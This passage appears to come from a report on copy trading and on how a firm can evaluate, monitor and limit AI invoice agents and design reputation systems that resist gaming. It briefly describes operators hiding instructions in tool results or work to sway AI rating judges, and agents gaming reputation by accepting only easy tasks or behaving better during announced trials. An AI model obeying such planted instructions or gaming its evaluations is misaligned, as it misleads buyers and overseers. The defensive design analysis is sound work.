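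Frequent trading multiplies some of these costs. Suppose a leader gains 15% in a year by moving the whole account in and out of the market 50 times. If the follower's price is 0.1% worse on each of those 100 trades, slippage takes about 10 percentage points off the gain before the leader takes a share. In *AStockArena* (2026), 12 AI models earned 3.95% on average when a simulation gave them the quoted prices, and 1.86% when the same trading decisions were simulated with every price 0.2% worse.

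Trading costs can also change which leader is best to copy. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) ranked 12 trading strategies in an artificial market. A wider gap between buying and selling prices changed the ranking more than a delay that left about half of the orders unfilled. The changes depended on how often and how much each strategy traded. A follower choosing between two leaders with similar returns should therefore usually prefer the one who trades less.

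A follower can pay much more than the leader for a thinly traded asset. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied joke cryptocurrencies on a site where a formula raises the price with every purchase. If the pool holds Y coins and the leader buys q of them, a follower who immediately buys the same number pays Y/(Y − 2q) times as much. The follower pays 2% more than the leader if each buys 1% of the pool, and 25% more if each buys 10%.

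The accounts that the researchers' AI system chose to copy earned 14% per coin on average, but their followers would have earned an estimated 3%. Accounts chosen with standard statistical models also made money, but their followers would have lost money. These estimates are for a follower who trades as much as the leader, so someone copying with smaller sums would lose less. Luo and colleagues also describe leaders who profit from their followers' trades. These leaders buy a coin early through accounts that look unconnected, wait for followers to push up the price, and then sell to them, so the followers' losses make the leader's record look better.

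*Beyond Profit Rankings* reports an October 2026 trial on Polymarket that measured followers' prices with real money. The follower's account made 20 purchases of about $1 each, typically confirmed almost two minutes after the leader's trade. It paid more than the leader 13 times, about the same five times and less twice. On average it paid 0.6 cents more per share, or about 20 cents across all 20 purchases if a share typically cost 60 cents.

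We can learn much less from the trial's profits. The simulated account made 283 purchases over 12 days and gained about 44, but it would have lost 11.89 without a single bet on the price of the cryptocurrency Ether, which earned 56.07. The live account ran for only the last six days and never made the Ether bet, because a data check blocked it. Luck alone would typically move the total from 20 one-dollar purchases at 60 cents a share by about $3.65 in either direction, which is more than the roughly $3 that the live account lost. The trial therefore can't show whether copying these leaders makes money.

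Followers' returns also depend on when they join. Say a leader gains 40% in one year with $10,000 of followers' money, then loses 10% the next year with $100,000. The leader's record shows a 26% gain over two years, but the followers as a group have lost $6,000. *Mind the Gap 2026* (Ptak, 2026) estimates that the average dollar in US funds earned 8.7% a year over the decade to 2025, while the funds returned 9.9%.

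Ptak acknowledges that the gap doesn't measure bad decisions, since even investing part of every pay cheque can produce one. *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds’ Returns* (Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) re-examines Morningstar's method and puts the cost of poor timing at only 0.10% a year. *Do Investors Really Lose 15% of Fund Returns to Bad Timing?* (Riley, 2026) points out that if returns were random, people who bought after good years would show a gap even though chasing returns had cost them nothing. In the example, the latecomers did lose 10%, but waiting for a good year was a mistake only if good years tend to precede bad ones.

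### How long a trial needs to be

The number of jobs in a trial depends on the two success rates that the firm wants to tell apart:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the rate the firm wants to rule out and p₁ is the rate it hopes for. The two constants are set so that an agent at p₀ has a 5% chance of passing and an agent at p₁ has an 80% chance. Distinguishing a rate of 88% from one of 80% takes about 136 jobs. In the firm's planned trial of 100 invoices, an agent with a rate of 88% would pass only about 70% of the time.

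The firm would need about 2,400 jobs to distinguish B's estimated 88.4% from the break-even rate of 86.7%. If it delegates only easy invoices, it needs about 47 jobs to distinguish 97% from 86.7%, so the 50 easy invoices already in the trial are enough. If the firm requires at least 48 of the 50 to be correct, a 97% agent passes 81% of the time and a break-even agent 3% of the time. But if all eight finalists were break-even agents, there would be a 21% chance that at least one passed, so the firm should test the winner on a second batch.

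The 50 hard invoices are unlikely to change the decision about A or B. Even a perfect score would raise B's estimate for hard jobs only to 146 of 170, or 85.9%, which is still below break-even. Because A's record on hard jobs is so short, 47 correct would raise its estimate to 87.5%, but it has only about a 2% chance of doing that well. The hard invoices are still worth including because one of the other six finalists may be good at them.

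### Testing an agent after it has the job

An operator may take special care during an announced trial, so the firm should keep testing afterwards by mixing invoices with known answers into the ordinary work. These test invoices should look like real suppliers' invoices and arrive by the usual route, and the firm should block any payments on them. If the agent mishandles 10% of large invoices, there is a 90% chance that it will mishandle at least one of 22 large test invoices.

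The test invoices need to cover the full range of amounts, because a dishonest operator could handle hundreds of small ones properly while waiting for a payment worth stealing. If the operator makes 10 cents on each of 500 invoices a month, two years of honest work is worth $1,200. Stealing a single $5,000 payment would bring in more, so the prospect of future business won't deter the operator. The threat of prosecution might, if the firm knows who the operator is.

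Blind tests can't catch an operator who steals only once, on a real invoice. The firm should therefore let the agent pay only into bank accounts already on file, and have a person approve any new or changed account.

### Do leaders change before they collapse?

Followers could also protect themselves by watching for warning signs, such as a leader who starts taking bigger risks. Syuan Wei Peng of Mnemox AI tested this idea in *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups*, using public records from the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. Peng followed 10,395 leaderboard accounts, including those that failed, until the end of April 2026. Each had held at least $25,000 at some point before June 2025.

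An account counted as collapsed if it fell more than 70% from its peak and did not recover to 80% of that peak within 30 days. Trading losses also had to account for at least half of the fall. Without that condition, 65% of the apparent collapses would have been withdrawals. Peng excluded three days on which at least 3% of active accounts collapsed together, since one trader's habits can't predict a market-wide fall. That left 2,621 collapses, equal to about a quarter of the accounts.

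Peng had enough data on 2,477 of these to look for a change in behaviour before the account first fell 10% below its peak. The signs were unusually high leverage (borrowing relative to the account's size), adding to losing positions at high leverage, and using fewer stop orders, which close a position automatically at a set price.

| What happened first | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changed before the loss | 216 | 9% |
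| Behaviour changed with the loss or after it | 546 | 22% |
| No gradual change in behaviour | 1,706 | 69% |
| Behaviour changed, but timing of the loss unknown | 9 | under 1% |

In the 216 cases with an early sign, the median warning was 13 days, and higher leverage was the sign in all but one.

Peng also built a detector that combined measures of leverage, risk controls and emotional trading. Peng pre-registered the study, fixing the detector's design and settings in a dated record before looking at the test data. The test used 990 accounts that collapsed and 404 that stayed stable. Given one of each, the detector rated the collapsing account as riskier 49% of the time, no better than chance. The table compares its alarms with those of three simpler rules.

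| Alarm | Collapses flagged early | Stable accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Peng's detector | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Unusually high leverage | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Accelerating losses | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| More leverage while adding to a losing position | 15.3% | 17.1% |

Only the leverage alarm went off noticeably more often for accounts that later collapsed, but it would still be of little use to a follower. If 250 of 1,000 leaders were going to collapse, it would flag about 26 of those 250 and 56 of the other 750.

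Some warning signs may not be visible in the data. Peng estimated leverage from the pattern of orders, not from actual borrowing. The dates of the losses may also be imprecise. The three excluded days were all Wednesdays, and the other collapses fall on 48 dates in just under 48 weeks, which suggests the data contain about one account value a week. Peng also chose accounts by size, so some may have had no followers, and all traded on one exchange. Mnemox AI may have an interest in selling monitoring tools, but the result counts against such tools and overturned a more favourable finding from an earlier version of the project.

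### What a loss limit can do

Peng recommends a plain loss limit, which stops the copying once the account has fallen by a set amount. If nothing changes before the loss, the loss is the first available signal, so a limit should work at least as early as any monitor of behaviour. The published comparison does not include a plain loss limit, so this is an argument rather than a test result.

Some exchanges let followers set such a limit. Bitget offers one along with a maximum slippage, according to Coin Bureau (2026). Say a follower commits $1,000 and sets the limit at 20%. If the leader's positions lose value slowly, the follower gets out with about $800. If they fall 70% before anyone can sell, the follower has $300 left.

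A loss limit can also remove a leader who has done nothing unusual. If a leader's yearly returns average zero and typically vary by 30 percentage points, there is about an even chance that the account will fall 20% below its starting value at some point in the year. Committing only $1,000 is more reliable protection, because without borrowing the follower can't lose more than that, however sudden the collapse.

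Stopping after a loss helps even less when a single act does most of the damage. In the earlier example of criminals posing as suppliers, an agent that missed a fifth of the frauds would cost the firm an average of $4 per invoice, which cancels out the savings from delegation. Dismissing the agent afterwards wouldn't recover the money, so a person should phone the supplier on a known number before approving new bank details.

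### Spending limits that fake reviews cannot raise

If an agent's spending limit depends on its rating, fake reviews can increase the amount at risk. Zhang and colleagues designed a payment system called AgentValve to prevent this. Each participant extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to others. A payment goes through only if a chain of participants from the buyer to the seller has enough unused trust. The payment ties up that trust until the buyer reports on the job. A bad report destroys the trust, while a good one frees it and adds more, so an agent's limit can grow with its record of paid work.

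Suppose honest participants have extended a total of $20 of trust to a group of dishonest sellers. The group can create 10,000 fake identities that praise one another, but under AgentValve it can't put more than $20 of honest participants' money at risk at any one time. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, limits based on the number of good reviews or the value of reported sales rose in proportion to the number of fake identities, while AgentValve's limit stayed the same.

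The limit does not cap total losses over time. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the reporting deadline, the system frees the trust and the same sellers can cheat again. AgentValve also blocks many honest payments while the network is small. In a test network built from Ethereum transactions, only half of the sampled payments went through even at the loosest settings, mostly because participants had not extended enough trust to one another.

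A simpler rule is enough for the invoice firm. The firm can set a fixed daily limit on the total an agent may pay out, and raise it only after checking the agent's work on the firm's own invoices.

### Splitting the work

Splitting the easy invoices evenly between A and B would limit the damage if one of them suddenly got worse. It would cost only about $33 more per 1,000 invoices than using A alone, and it would let the firm keep comparing the two.

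The firm could also have both agents process every easy invoice and send the ones they disagree on to staff. If their errors are unrelated, both will get the same invoice wrong about once in 1,000. The firm would then gain $3.31 per easy invoice after paying the second agent's 40-cent fee, compared with $3.15 from A alone. But if both agents run on the same model and make the same mistake on 1.5% of invoices, the gain falls to $3.01, and the second agent isn't worth its fee.

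The firm should ask both operators which model they use, and it can look for shared weaknesses in the trial. If A fails on 14 of the 50 hard invoices and B fails on 10, about three of their failures should overlap by chance. An overlap of eight would suggest that their errors are related, although some invoices may be hard for any agent. Followers who split their money among several leaders face a similar problem, because many leaders can lose money on the same day.

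### Stopping an agent and reopening the choice

Once an agent is at work, the firm will want to keep checking whether it is still good enough. Repeating an ordinary statistical test every day would eventually produce a false alarm. A sequential test avoids this because it allows for repeated checking. Peng's detector used a more complex version of the same idea.

For easy invoices, the firm could compare a good agent, at 97%, with one at 87%, which is close to break-even. It starts a score at 1 and updates it after each invoice that an accountant has checked:

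- After a failure, multiply the score by 0.13/0.03, or 4.33.
- After a success, multiply it by 0.87/0.97, or 0.90.
- If the score reaches 20, stop using the agent and investigate.

Each multiplier is the chance of that result if the agent succeeds 87% of the time, divided by its chance if the agent succeeds 97% of the time. If the true rate is 97%, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Three failures in the first 15 invoices would be enough to stop the agent. An agent that succeeded 87% of the time from the start would last about 37 checked invoices on average.

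After a long run of successes the score is far below 1, so the test would be slow to detect if the agent then got worse. The firm can reset the score to 1 each month, but each reset brings a new false-alarm risk of up to 5%. The test suits invoices because most failures are small and the agent does many jobs. A follower can't rely on it because a leader's first clear failure may empty the account.

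Reasons to reopen the choice include an alarm, a new model, and changes in the firm's mix of invoices or in what failures cost. If better controls cut the cost of a failure from $30 to $20, the break-even rate would fall to 80%, and B would break even on hard invoices too.

Without such a reason, switching may not be worth the trouble, even though *When Influence Misleads* found that eToro users who often changed leaders did slightly better. A's advantage over B is about 13 cents per easy invoice, so if changing agents cost $500, the firm would need to process about 3,700 easy invoices to recover the money.

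## Designing a reputation system that is hard to game

The invoice firm has had to correct the marketplace's ratings on its own, and every other careful buyer would have to repeat that work. The marketplace could do much of it once for everyone, because it decides who can open an account, which jobs count and what buyers see. A regulator or a large buyer can also impose some of these rules. Operators will adapt to any rule, so the designer has to consider what each rule encourages them to do.

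### What counts as an identity

The marketplace could let anyone register a name for free, charge for each name, or tie every name to a verified person or company. Free names make it easy for good newcomers to enter, but they also make it easy for an operator with a bad record to start again under a new name.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled repeated dealings among strangers who can change their names. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built a record, and in this model no other arrangement does much better. If people treated newcomers well, a cheat could change names after every fraud and be treated well again. Prost describes an early reputation system, Sporas, that applied the same idea by starting newcomers at the lowest possible score, so nobody could gain by changing names.

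Suppose an established operator earns $300 a month and could make $1,500 by cheating a customer. If a new name gets work immediately, the operator loses nothing by cheating and starting again. If a new name earns nothing for six months, starting again costs $1,800 in lost income, which is more than the operator would make by cheating. But every honest newcomer also goes without that $1,800.

An entry fee of $1,800 would have a similar effect, and buyers could then trust newcomers from the start. But it would also keep out honest operators who expect to earn less than the fee. Friedman and Resnick's other solution is a free name that nobody can replace. A trusted body gives each person one name per market, using encryption so that it can't tell which name belongs to whom. This works less well for companies, because one person can set up several.

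For the invoice marketplace, the simplest option is probably to verify the company behind each listing and show all of its listings together. An operator could evade this check by using shell companies or paying someone else to register, but either would cost far more than opening another free account.

The marketplace must also decide what happens to an agent's ratings when its operator changes the model. Old ratings may no longer apply, but if each version starts a new record, an operator can erase a run of failures by releasing a trivial update. Showing the current version's results next to the operator's whole history avoids both problems, but buyers then have to read two figures.

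### Which results enter the record

If anyone can leave a rating, the record includes ratings from unhappy customers, but fake ratings cost almost nothing, as on the ERC-8004 registry. Fakes cost more if only customers who have paid a commission can leave ratings.

Neither rule records the jobs that an agent turns down. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, that an agent can improve its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose in *AgentReputation* to keep a separate record for each type of work. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate. Another has done fewer debugging jobs but has also done 30 security audits, and expert reviewers judged 85% of those successful. For a security audit, the system ignores the debugging jobs and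 favours the second agent.

Separate cards give operators a reason to argue about which card a job belongs on. If an operator can relabel an easy invoice as hard after its agent fails, the failure will hurt the agent's record less. The marketplace should therefore lock the label before the agent starts, and record declined jobs under the same label.

Many customers never leave a rating, so another option is to collect ratings automatically. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a shared rating service for the tools, data sources and agents that AI agents use. After an agent uses a tool, software can send the request and part of the result to a small AI model, which writes the rating. The tool's operator might hide instructions in the result to influence the rating. Cairn's rules give any such attempt a score of zero, but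 that helps only if the model notices it.

### Who verifies the results

A customer may not notice an error, or may lie about one. Tomašev and colleagues describe reputation sabotage, in which someone hires a competitor's agent and falsely reports that it failed. The alternatives have their own weaknesses:

| Who or what checks the work | Main advantage | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
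| Customer | Knows what the job was for | Rate one's own agent highly, or a rival's badly |
| Independent auditor | Can find errors that the customer missed | Bribe the auditor, or prepare only for known checks |
| AI judge | Cheap enough to check every job | Hide instructions to the judge in the work |
| Cryptographic proof | Shows that a stated program ran correctly | Run a flawed program correctly |
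| Panel paid to agree with the majority | Needs no central authority | Fill the panel with linked accounts |

Audits can deter shortcuts even if they cover few jobs. Suppose an operator saves 10 cents on each invoice by skipping a check of the bank details, and the marketplace audits 2% of jobs at random. If the audits always catch a skipped check, a penalty above $5 (10 cents divided by 0.02) makes skipping unprofitable. Chishti and colleagues recommend assigning verifiers at random, so that an operator can't choose a friendly one.

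Tomašev and colleagues would check most jobs only if someone complains. The agent puts down a deposit before it starts, and the system treats the job as successful unless the customer challenges it within a set period. The customer must deposit an equal amount to make a challenge. If an automatic check can't settle the dispute, a panel decides. Most jobs need no review, which keeps costs down, and the customer's deposit discourages false complaints. But a customer who lost $30 may not want to risk a $200 deposit, and an overpaid invoice may not be discovered until the period is over. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore lower an agent's reputation for errors found later, even when the payment is final.

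### How to summarise the results

Cairn uses a version of the beta formula rather than a plain average, so scores shrink towards a neutral 0.5. One rating of zero lowers a new agent's score only to 0.46, but 20 arriving together lower it to about 0.10, so shrinkage gives little protection against someone who controls 20 accounts.

In Chard and colleagues' simulations, the scores of agents that sometimes failed ended up within 0.017 of their true success rates, on average. But the system broke down quickly once dishonest raters approached half of the total. A better formula can't solve this problem, because the share of dishonest raters depends on who can open an account.

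Cairn also halves the weight of each rating every three days, which may suit a data service that can break or recover overnight. An operator could exploit this by waiting. Three weeks after 20 failures, an agent's score would be back to about 0.50, the same as for an agent with no ratings. Cairn publishes a confidence figure with each score, so a careful user would see that little evidence supported it, but not why. For an invoice agent that does 20 jobs a month, the marketplace would need ratings to keep their weight for much longer.

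Another way to combine several measures is to rank each agent by its worst one. Suppose an agent scores 50 out of 100 for accuracy, 60 for speed and 70 for customer ratings. If its operator buys enough fake ratings to raise the last score to 100, the agent's average rises from 60 to 70, but its lowest score is still 50. In Prost's simulations of a scientific publishing network, this method made fake identities and colluding groups lose rank once they went beyond a small scale, but it also made the ranking of honest accounts follow their quality less closely. An honest agent with one unlucky or badly measured score would rank too low.

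### What to display

If buyers see only the best agents, the marketplace collects little evidence about the rest. Chard and colleagues tested this with agents that always gave wrong answers. They measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 when the system flags every liar and no other agent. The score was 1.00 when the system assigned work at random and 0.94 when agents with better scores were more likely to get work. It fell to 0.07 when only agents above a minimum score could get work, because the system never gathered enough evidence against the agents it excluded. Users didn't necessarily hire more liars under the minimum, but a good agent with an unlucky start could be shut out in the same way.

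The marketplace could assign some low-risk jobs by lottery among agents with few ratings. Operators would then have a reason to enter under many names. Against 40 other newcomers, an operator would get about 2% of these jobs with one name and 20% with ten. The draw should therefore give each verified operator one entry, however many agents it lists.

If a badge requires a 95% success rate, the operator of an agent at 95.2% has a strong reason to refuse the next hard invoice. The marketplace could instead show a range, such as "probably between 91% and 97%", along with the share of offered jobs that the agent accepted.

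Circle's *Building the Open Agentic Economy* (2026) says that a trustworthy ranking should never sell positions in its main results and should label any advertisement. Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar that agents use for nearly all x402 payments, also wants rankings to be free to read and competing companies to be able to build their own from the same data. If one company's ranking becomes biased, buyers can switch to another, but operators will also have more information about how to climb each one.

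### Testing market rules in a simulation

Even an accurate ranking can give most of the work to a few agents, because software can do many jobs at once. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) studies this with AI-Work, a simulated marketplace where agents bid for jobs or spend a round training. Each agent has a separate public reputation for each type of job.

In one experiment, 100 agents made random choices, and the researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every agent gets the same amount and close to 1 if one agent gets everything. Averaged over 20 runs, the coefficient was 0.70 with a single type of job and 0.24 when agents had a separate reputation for each of 64 types.

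The drop may reflect that a high reputation in one of 64 categories wins fewer jobs than a high reputation when there is only one category. These agents chose at random, so it doesn't show that real operators would find a niche and specialise. More categories also leave less evidence in each. Agent B's 400 jobs spread over 64 categories would average about six per category, and most of its scores would depend mostly on luck. An operator could also ask for a very narrow category, such as handwritten invoices from one country, and advertise its agent as the best in it. The invoice marketplace might start with two or three categories and add more only when agents' results clearly differ between them.

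Chiu and colleagues then let eight language models choose the bids and training, although in the main experiments a formula, rather than real work, determined the quality of each job. The platform scored each bid by reputation^0.6 × (budget/price)^0.4, plus some random variation. Before that variation, an agent with a reputation of 0.8 bidding the whole budget scores 0.87. An agent with a reputation of 0.6 bidding 55% of the budget scores 0.93, so it will often win despite its lower reputation. GPT-OSS-120B had the largest market share. Its winning bids averaged 55% of the budget, but it also had one of the highest reputations.

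When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another and trained less than they did with sealed bids. Buyers need to know what a service costs, but a marketplace can show them current offers without publishing what earlier customers paid.

The researchers also compared a flat fee with pay based on the quality of the work. Under the flat fee, poor work hurt an agent only by lowering its reputation for later jobs. Performance-based pay led agents to train more over time and increased the overall value of the market.

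The invoice marketplace could keep the 40-cent fee but require the operator to pay $2 towards each failure. The operator of an agent with a 97% success rate would then pay an average of 6 cents per invoice, and the operator of one with an 87% rate would pay 26 cents. This favours good agents, but it would give operators more reason to refuse hard invoices and dispute failures. Performance-based pay therefore works best when somebody independent can check the result cheaply.

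### When a better reputation makes cheating pay

A better reputation doesn't always make an operator safer, because the operator has more to lose by cheating but also attracts more business and so has more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models both effects. In the model, reputation depends on how good the ratings are and how much evidence supports them. In each period, the operator either works honestly or takes some of the money entrusted to the agent and then continues with a damaged reputation or a new name.

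An operator stays honest if cheating is worth no more than honest work. The value of cheating is the money taken, minus any lost stake and the cost of starting again, plus the value of later business under the new name. The value of honesty is the fee, minus the cost of good work and of holding the stake, plus the value of later business under the old name. In symbols, the condition is

(θ − s)v − k + βV_new ≤ (f − as)v − c + βV_old

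Here v is the value of the work entrusted to the agent in one period. The operator can take a share θ of v by cheating or earn a share f as its honest fee. The stake is a share s of v, and holding each dollar of stake costs an amount a per period. Starting again costs k, and good work costs c. V_new and V_old are the values of all later business under the new and old names, and β is the weight the operator gives to the next period compared with this one.

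Suppose the operator's fee is 6% of the money it handles, it could steal 70% of that money, and β is 0.9 per month, as in one of Gatta and colleagues' examples. For simplicity, also assume that good work costs nothing extra, starting again under a new name costs $500, and the new name brings in no business. If the amount of work stays the same, honest fees are worth a total of 0.06v/(1 − 0.9), or 0.6v. The last two rows add a stake of 20% that costs the operator 3% a month to hold.

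| Work entrusted each month | Stake | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating once |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | None | $600 | $200 |
| $10,000 | None | $6,000 | $6,500 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $540 | $0 |
| $10,000 | $2,000 | $5,400 | $4,500 |

Without a stake, the operator does better by staying honest until the agent handles more than $5,000 a month. Beyond that, cheating pays more.

When reputation changes slowly and there is no stake, the temptation to cheat rises with reputation if θ is greater than f/(1 − β). This holds in the example, where θ is 0.7 and f/(1 − β) is 0.6. If β were 0.95, f/(1 − β) would be 1.2, and a better reputation would make the operator less likely to cheat. Gatta and colleagues note that β is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often, since the next fee comes sooner.

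The values in the model are illustrations, not estimates from a real market. The model also assumes that cheating always damages the operator's reputation and that luck doesn't affect ratings. An operator who expects to avoid detection would have more reason to cheat than the formula suggests.

### What misconduct should cost

In the example, the 20% stake makes honesty the better choice at any volume, but it also takes a tenth of an honest operator's income, $60 of every $600 in fees. Gatta and colleagues find that a larger stake never leads an honest operator to put more effort into quality and may lead it to put in less. The stake makes extra business less profitable, so the operator has less reason to attract it by doing good work. The marketplace could reduce the cost of holding the stake by paying interest on it. If holding the stake cost more than the fee brought in, honest work would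 be unprofitable.

Honest newcomers may again be at a disadvantage, this time because a stake is harder for them to afford. The stake in the model is proportional to the work, so a small operator deposits little. Under AgentReputation, however, an agent with little strong evidence might have to deposit more for the same job. Suppose a newcomer must deposit 40% of $10,000 and borrows the money at 3% a month, while an established operator deposits 20% from savings that would otherwise earn 1% a month. The newcomer pays $120 a month in interest, a fifth of its fees, while the established operator gives up $20. The marketplace could reduce the burden by starting newcomers on jobs where there is little to steal.

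The marketplace should also record serious misconduct separately from ordinary failures. If agent B's operator stole a payment and the system counted it as one failed job, B's success rate would fall only from 93% to 92.8%. Gatta and colleagues find that operators generally have less reason to cheat when misconduct forces them to start a new record than when they can keep part of the old one. A forced restart works only if starting again is expensive. It would also ruin an operator who was wrongly accused, so the marketplace needs an appeal process and should hold the stake until the appeal is over.

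### Giving more authority to agents with better records

Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent's authority should grow with its reputation. New agents would have low spending limits and close supervision, and agents with strong records could work with little oversight. This reduces the amount of checking, and the prospect of more freedom gives operators a reason to do good work.

However, the model by Gatta and colleagues suggests that this could be dangerous for agents that handle money. In the example without a stake, an operator who gains by being honest at a monthly limit of $1,000 would gain by stealing if the limit were raised to $10,000 as a reward for honest work. The marketplace could raise the required stake along with the limit. It could also give agents with good records more freedom only in work that people can undo. Agent B might then match invoices to orders without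 supervision, while a person still approved payments to new bank accounts.

Tomašev and colleagues would also cancel an agent's permissions automatically if its reputation suddenly dropped. This could limit the damage from an agent that starts making mistakes, but it would act too late to stop a single large theft. A rival could also trigger the cancellation with false complaints. Zhang and colleagues recognise a similar weakness in AgentValve, their payment system based on limited trust. A dishonest buyer can deliberately leave bad feedback and use up trust that honest payments need. The marketplace could respond to a sudden drop by holding new payments until a person reviews the complaints.

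### Four proposals and how far their designers have tested them

The designers of two of the four main proposals have tested them, and neither set of tests measured how well agents did paid jobs.

| Proposal | Main idea | What the designers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent AI Delegation (Tomašev and colleagues) | Signed evidence of past work, stakes, and authority that grows with reputation | Nothing yet |
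| AgentReputation (Chishti and colleagues) | Separate records by type of work, with more weight on stronger checks | Nothing yet |
| Cairn (Chard and colleagues) | Shared ratings that fade with time | Simulated attacks, a search test, and ratings of real agents' comments |
| Anduin (*Anduin* (2026)) | A ranking for each buyer based on payment records | Predictions of real buyers' later choices, and the cost of simulated attacks |

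Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's ratings on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. An AI judge rated three comments by each of 5,000 active agents. Its ratings had almost no correlation (0.02) with the agents' popularity on the platform. A second AI judge largely agreed with the first (correlation 0.85), but two models can share mistaken preferences. The test also didn't cover paid jobs.

In Cairn's search test, Chard and colleagues described a task and checked whether the search returned the tool that an agent had actually used for it. Most tools appeared among the first five results 72% of the time, but tools with mainly bad ratings appeared only 34% of the time. A buyer who searches for a task may therefore never see the warnings about a badly rated tool, and a tool's absence from the results doesn't show that it is safe.

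Circle's researchers tested Anduin on 66.1 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, from March to August 2026. They built rankings from the 90 days up to 21 June, then measured how well the rankings predicted which providers 813 buyers would later pay for the first time. Cryptured's *Circle Anduin Research Tests Payment-Based Reputation* (2026) points out that the test measured later purchases, not quality or safety. A ranking could therefore score well by correctly predicting that a firm will hire a popular but careless invoice agent, which doesn't help the firm.

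The 813 buyers were also only 0.6% of the 136,646 in the data. The test covered only providers that at least two buyers had already paid, so it provides little evidence of how the system would treat newcomers.

The researchers measured the cost of an attack on Anduin by adding a dishonest provider that could create any number of fake buyers. The fake buyers paid providers that a real buyer already used, to make the dishonest provider look like a natural next choice. Anduin protects against this better than counting all payments equally would, because some of the attacker's money goes to other providers. But the payments in the data averaged only about 9 cents, so an attacker might not need to spend much.

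An earlier paper, *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (Shi and Joo, 2025), proposes TraceRank, which gives more weight to payments from accounts that already have a good reputation. A new fake account would have little influence, but the owner of a reputable account could sell endorsements by making payments from it. Circle itself accepts that payment volume alone doesn't prove quality. A marketplace could use payments to confirm that a job took place, and audits to check how well the agent did it.

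### What copy-trading rules could offer

Regulators have dealt with copy trading for longer than with AI agents. IOSCO's 2025 report sets out non-binding good practices for them to consider. Under existing law, the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, treats automatic copying as portfolio management, so a firm that offers it needs a licence and must check that the service suits each client. The main remedies under discussion are duties for the traders being copied, disclosure, verified records and rules about fees.

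Duties would make up for the lack of a contract between leaders and followers. Sue Guan argues that leaders act much like money managers, which supports requiring them to consider their followers' interests. The equivalent for agents would be a contract that makes the operator responsible for careless work and undisclosed conflicts of interest. The main objections are that small leaders and operators might leave because of the cost, and that a duty is hard to enforce against someone anonymous or abroad. A regulator could place the duty on the platform instead, which is easier to find and can decide whom to admit.

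Requiring disclosure is easier. Platforms could require leaders to reveal how the platform pays them, how much of their own money is at risk, and which portfolios they have closed. Operators could have to reveal model changes, discontinued agents and payments for placement. But disclosure may not be enough, since many people in the experiment by Freer and colleagues chose high earners despite a warning. It may work better when an AI assistant reads the listings, provided the information is in a standard form.

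Verified records would prevent the falsified returns that IOSCO describes. A copy-trading platform already has the account data, so it can calculate each leader's results itself and include open positions and closed portfolios. An invoice marketplace can confirm that a customer paid for a job, but only an audit would show that the agent processed the invoice correctly. An official label could also make buyers too confident, because a verified record can still result from luck or hidden risk.

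Fee rules could stop leaders from taking a share of profits while followers bear all the losses. A regulator could let leaders collect their share only when a follower's account reaches a new high, or require them to keep some of their own money in the strategy. Foster and Young showed why such rules can't reliably separate skilled traders from lucky ones. A flat fee removes the reward for extreme bets, but a leader who collects it from every follower still earns more by attracting more followers. Fee rules may work better for invoice processing, because someone can check whether an invoice matches its order, and the operator can refund the fee if it doesn't.

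Rules for copy trading may already cover an AI agent that acts as a leader, since followers take the same financial risk whether a person or a program chooses the trades. They generally won't cover an invoice agent, which doesn't invest anyone's money. The marketplace could adopt similar rules in its own terms, but strict rules might drive away operators who pay it commission. A large buyer doesn't depend on that commission and could refuse to hire any agent whose operator won't name its company, report model changes and accept random audits.
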